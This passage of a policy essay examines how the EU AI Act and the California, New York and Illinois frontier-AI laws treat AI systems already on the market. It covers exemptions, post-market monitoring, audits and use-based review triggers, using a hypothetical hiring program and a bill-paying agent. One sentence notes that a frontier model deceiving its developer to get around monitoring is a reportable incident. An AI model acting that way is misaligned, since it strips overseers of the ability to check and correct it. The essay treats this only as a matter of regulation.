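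Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025) called this approach "a significant divergence" from the rules for physical products. EU product law normally applies to each unit, so a toaster that reaches the market after a new rule takes effect must meet it even if the design is old. Treating software differently makes some sense, because a test of one copy is a test of them all, but nobody is required to test even the first copy of Shortlist.

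The exemption also covers nearly the whole Act. The Act's bans, such as the one on inferring employees' emotions at work, still apply to Shortlist, but its maker does not have to monitor the system or report serious incidents. Those duties are the parts of the Act best suited to old systems. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, so a rejected applicant could complain if she found out how the program had scored her.

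Other existing systems get a deadline instead:

| Already on the market | When it must comply |
| --- | --- |
| Generative AI that must mark its output as artificial | By 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

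If the maker also intends Shortlist for town councils, it must comply by August 2030 for those customers. By then it would have done the documentation and checks for the same software its private customers use, so a deadline for private employers would add little cost.

### What counts as a significant change

Article 111 does not define a significant change, but the Act's original preamble equates it with a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker did not plan for in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's amended text.

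This definition works badly for exempt systems. Shortlist never had a conformity assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to compare a new version with. It also never had to meet the requirements, which makes it hard to say whether a change has affected its compliance.

Moving Shortlist to a faster server would not end its exemption, but using it to decide whom to dismiss probably would, because that is a different purpose. Retraining it every year on recent applications is harder to classify. The maker of a newer system can describe such retraining in its conformity assessment, and the retraining then does not count as a substantial modification under the Act. Shortlist's maker has no such plan. A strict authority could say that the first retraining ended the exemption, while a lenient one might allow small updates that add up to a large change.

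Many AI systems will lose the exemption fairly soon for practical reasons. If Shortlist runs on a language model that its supplier retires in 2029, the maker will have to switch to another model, which would be hard to call a minor change. Makers that own their models and don't change them will keep the exemption longest.

It also discourages repairs. If the maker found that Shortlist scored older applicants unfairly and could fix this only by redesigning it, the redesign would bring the program under the whole Act. US air pollution law had a similar effect. In the 1970s, Congress exempted existing coal plants from strict limits unless their owners made major modifications, and some owners kept old plants running for decades.

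### Monitoring a system after its sale

Suppose a competing program goes on sale in January 2028, a month after the cut-off. Its maker must complete a conformity assessment and then carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing performance data throughout the program's life to check that it still meets the requirements. Some of the data will come from the employers that use the program.

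This duty applies even when the program has not changed, so it can reveal problems caused by changes in the world. If employers started hiring for different jobs, the program's old scoring might not suit the new applicants. The maker might see that women's share of recommended candidates had fallen from 48% to 35% while their share of applicants had stayed the same. That would be a good reason to investigate, but a maker that recorded only the program's speed would miss it.

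The July 2026 amendment gave makers more freedom over what to monitor. The European Commission can no longer impose a standard template for monitoring plans, and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Makers can adapt their plans to their products, but authorities will find the plans harder to compare.

Makers must also report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by a hiring program could qualify. But an applicant who does not get an interview seldom knows why, so incident reports will depend heavily on monitoring, at least in hiring.

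### Release reports and audits in three states

Under the state laws, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In the report, a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

Under California's SB 53, the developer largely decides when an old model needs a new report. Its safety framework, a published document on how it manages catastrophic risks, must describe how it determines that a model has changed enough to need one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis notes that the bill does not set specific standards for these disclosures. California can still fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so the framework's promises carry some legal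 weight if they are precise, but much less if they are vague.

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but needs the state's agreement to do so in New York. The yearly review covers the framework rather than each model, so a company could complete it every year without retesting a model it released in 2026.

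New York also requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement every two years. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, which are useful for reaching the company, but nothing about how its models behave.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the start date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

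Under the version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, an auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's framework requirements but does not have to test any model. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient.

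How much these audits help with old models depends on what developers promise. If a company's framework commits it to retesting every model twice a year, the auditor can check whether it did. If the framework covers only tests before release, the company could pass ten audits without ever retesting a model it has already released.

### An agent with a hundred times the use

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that pays household bills. It makes 1 million payments a day, and one in a million goes badly wrong, at an average cost of $10,000. If use grows to 100 million payments a day, the expected harm rises from $10,000 a day to $1 million, even though the developer has changed nothing.

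| Trigger | Does the growth set it off? |
| --- | --- |
| New or changed system | No |
| Yearly review or audit | No, it happens on the same date anyway |
| Incident report | Only if one incident is large enough |
| Revenue threshold | Only if the developer was below it and the growth brings in enough money |
| EU user thresholds | Possibly, depending on the kind of service |

The incident trigger can miss large losses that build up through small errors. In all three states, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The agent's errors would cost $1 billion in 1,000 days, but none would reach the threshold because the damage would be spread across about 100,000 separate incidents of around $10,000 each.

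A frontier model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts as a reportable incident, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. If the chance of any reportable incident was one in 10,000 a year before the growth in payments, and each payment carries the same risk, the chance afterwards is about 1%. A regulator who relied on incident reports would have about a 99% chance of receiving none in a given year.

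Revenue is a poor measure of use because prices can fall. If a small developer's agent earned $20 million a year, then handled 100 times as many payments at a 95% lower price per payment, it would earn $100 million a year, still below the $500 million threshold. The largest AI companies are already far above the threshold, so further growth does not give them any new duties.

The AI Act comes closer to counting use in its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, which requires its provider to evaluate it and reduce its risks. One criterion is reach, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. If the model behind the agent went from 500 of these users to 50,000, it would pass that threshold without any change to its design, though the Commission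 would still have to decide whether to designate it.

The EU's law on online services has a stronger volume trigger. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated "very large" and must then assess their risks and undergo an independent audit every year. The July 2026 amendment lets the Commission enforce the AI Act when AI is part of such a service, partly because of the service's reach. An agent inside a large search engine would be covered, but a separate app that pays bills might not count as a platform or search engine, however many people used it.

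Paying bills is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duty to monitor the agent after its sale would probably not apply either. The amendment lists agents under "Emerging AI technologies" in its codes for outside assessors' areas of expertise, but that label creates no duties.

### Should existing systems be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption is that buyers relied on the law as it stood. An employer that bought Shortlist in June 2027 obeyed that law, trained its staff and may have signed a five-year contract. If the maker had since gone out of business, nobody could produce the documents that the Act requires, and the employer would have to replace a program that seemed to work. The Act's original preamble lists legal certainty and continuity of use among the reasons for exempting existing systems.

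Cost is also a good argument for treating systems already in use more leniently. Recording where training data came from is much cheaper during collection than years later, and some makers would withdraw useful products rather than try to reconstruct those records.

A record of safe use can also be evidence, as it seems to be for medical devices that cite older predicates. It is weaker evidence for a hiring program, because few people notice when a qualified applicant does not get an interview, whereas patients and doctors usually notice when a pacemaker stops. The exemption also removes the duty to collect the data that would show whether Shortlist's record was good.

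Critics of the exemption object most to its length. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said the delay and the exemption together created "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU. Two programs with the same flaw can face different rules because one went on sale a week earlier. Suppose Shortlist wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants who have taken a career break. It harms 200 people a year if it screens 20,000 such applicants and 20,000 people if it screens 2 million, but it remains exempt in both cases.

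Reliance and cost justify giving companies time to comply, but not a permanent exemption. The missing standards are an even weaker justification, because companies' inability to comply in 2026 is no reason to excuse them in 2035. The EU accepted a deadline for systems intended for public authorities, and the same deadline for private employers would have given Shortlist's maker three years to prepare.

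If full compliance was too expensive, the EU could have applied only monitoring and incident reporting to existing systems. Neither requires the maker to reconstruct how it trained the system, so this would have been a much cheaper way to find out which old systems needed stricter treatment.

### Expiry dates, revalidation and volume triggers

The AI Act already sets expiry dates for the certificates that outside assessors issue. These certificates last at most four years for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and five years for AI in regulated products, and the assessor can extend them after another assessment. But of the systems on the list, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors. Makers of hiring programs assess their own products and receive no certificate that could expire.

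With an expiry date, a system loses its approval unless its maker shows that it is still acceptable. Renewal may become automatic, however, if too many people depend on the system. The SEC kept extending the pilot for market-wide circuit breakers, though each extension still required a decision. Legislators can also move the dates, as the EU has just done.

Scheduled revalidation is less drastic, because the system stays in use while the maker checks it. RTS 6 requires annual revalidation of trading algorithms. An AI maker could rerun its original tests on recent data and compare the results with those from the first release. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but it demands as much work for a program with ten users as for one with ten million. Routine checks can also become shallow, as Knight Capital's yearly reviews did.

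A volume trigger directs the work to systems whose use is growing. A fixed threshold, such as 10,000 business users, works only once, so a model that later grew to a million users would not set it off again. A rule based on multiples would keep working. If a maker had to review a system whenever its use reached *k* times the level at the last review, then growth by a factor of *G* would lead to this many reviews:

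reviews = log *G* / log *k*, rounded down

If a system's use grows a hundredfold, reviewing it at every doubling means six reviews, while reviewing it at every tenfold increase means two. Reviewing at every doubling takes more work but keeps use from growing far beyond what the last review considered. Tenfold may be enough for a hiring program, but an agent that moves money probably needs a review at every doubling, because many agents acting at once can cause harm that a smaller number would not.

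A volume rule also requires someone to count the tasks an agent performs. A developer that runs the agent on its own computers knows the number, but one that lets customers download the model may not. A company could also sell the same agent under five names to keep each below the limit. The state laws prevent a similar trick by adding together the revenue of affiliated companies, and a volume rule could add together the tasks performed by all products that use the same model.

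Suppose Shortlist's use grows tenfold by June 2029. The devices would work as follows:

| Device | First review | If the maker does nothing | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry after four years | June 2031 | It must stop selling Shortlist | Pressure to renew |
| Yearly revalidation | June 2028 | It breaks the law, but Shortlist stays in use | Checks become routine |
| Review at tenfold growth | June 2029 | It breaks the law, but Shortlist stays in use | Misses problems when use is steady |

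A law can combine a time limit with other triggers. New York already requires developers to renew their disclosure statements after two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when the information changes materially, whichever comes first. A similar rule could require new safety tests every two years or after a tenfold rise in use. The yearly audits in Illinois would then let an outsider check that the developer had counted use correctly.
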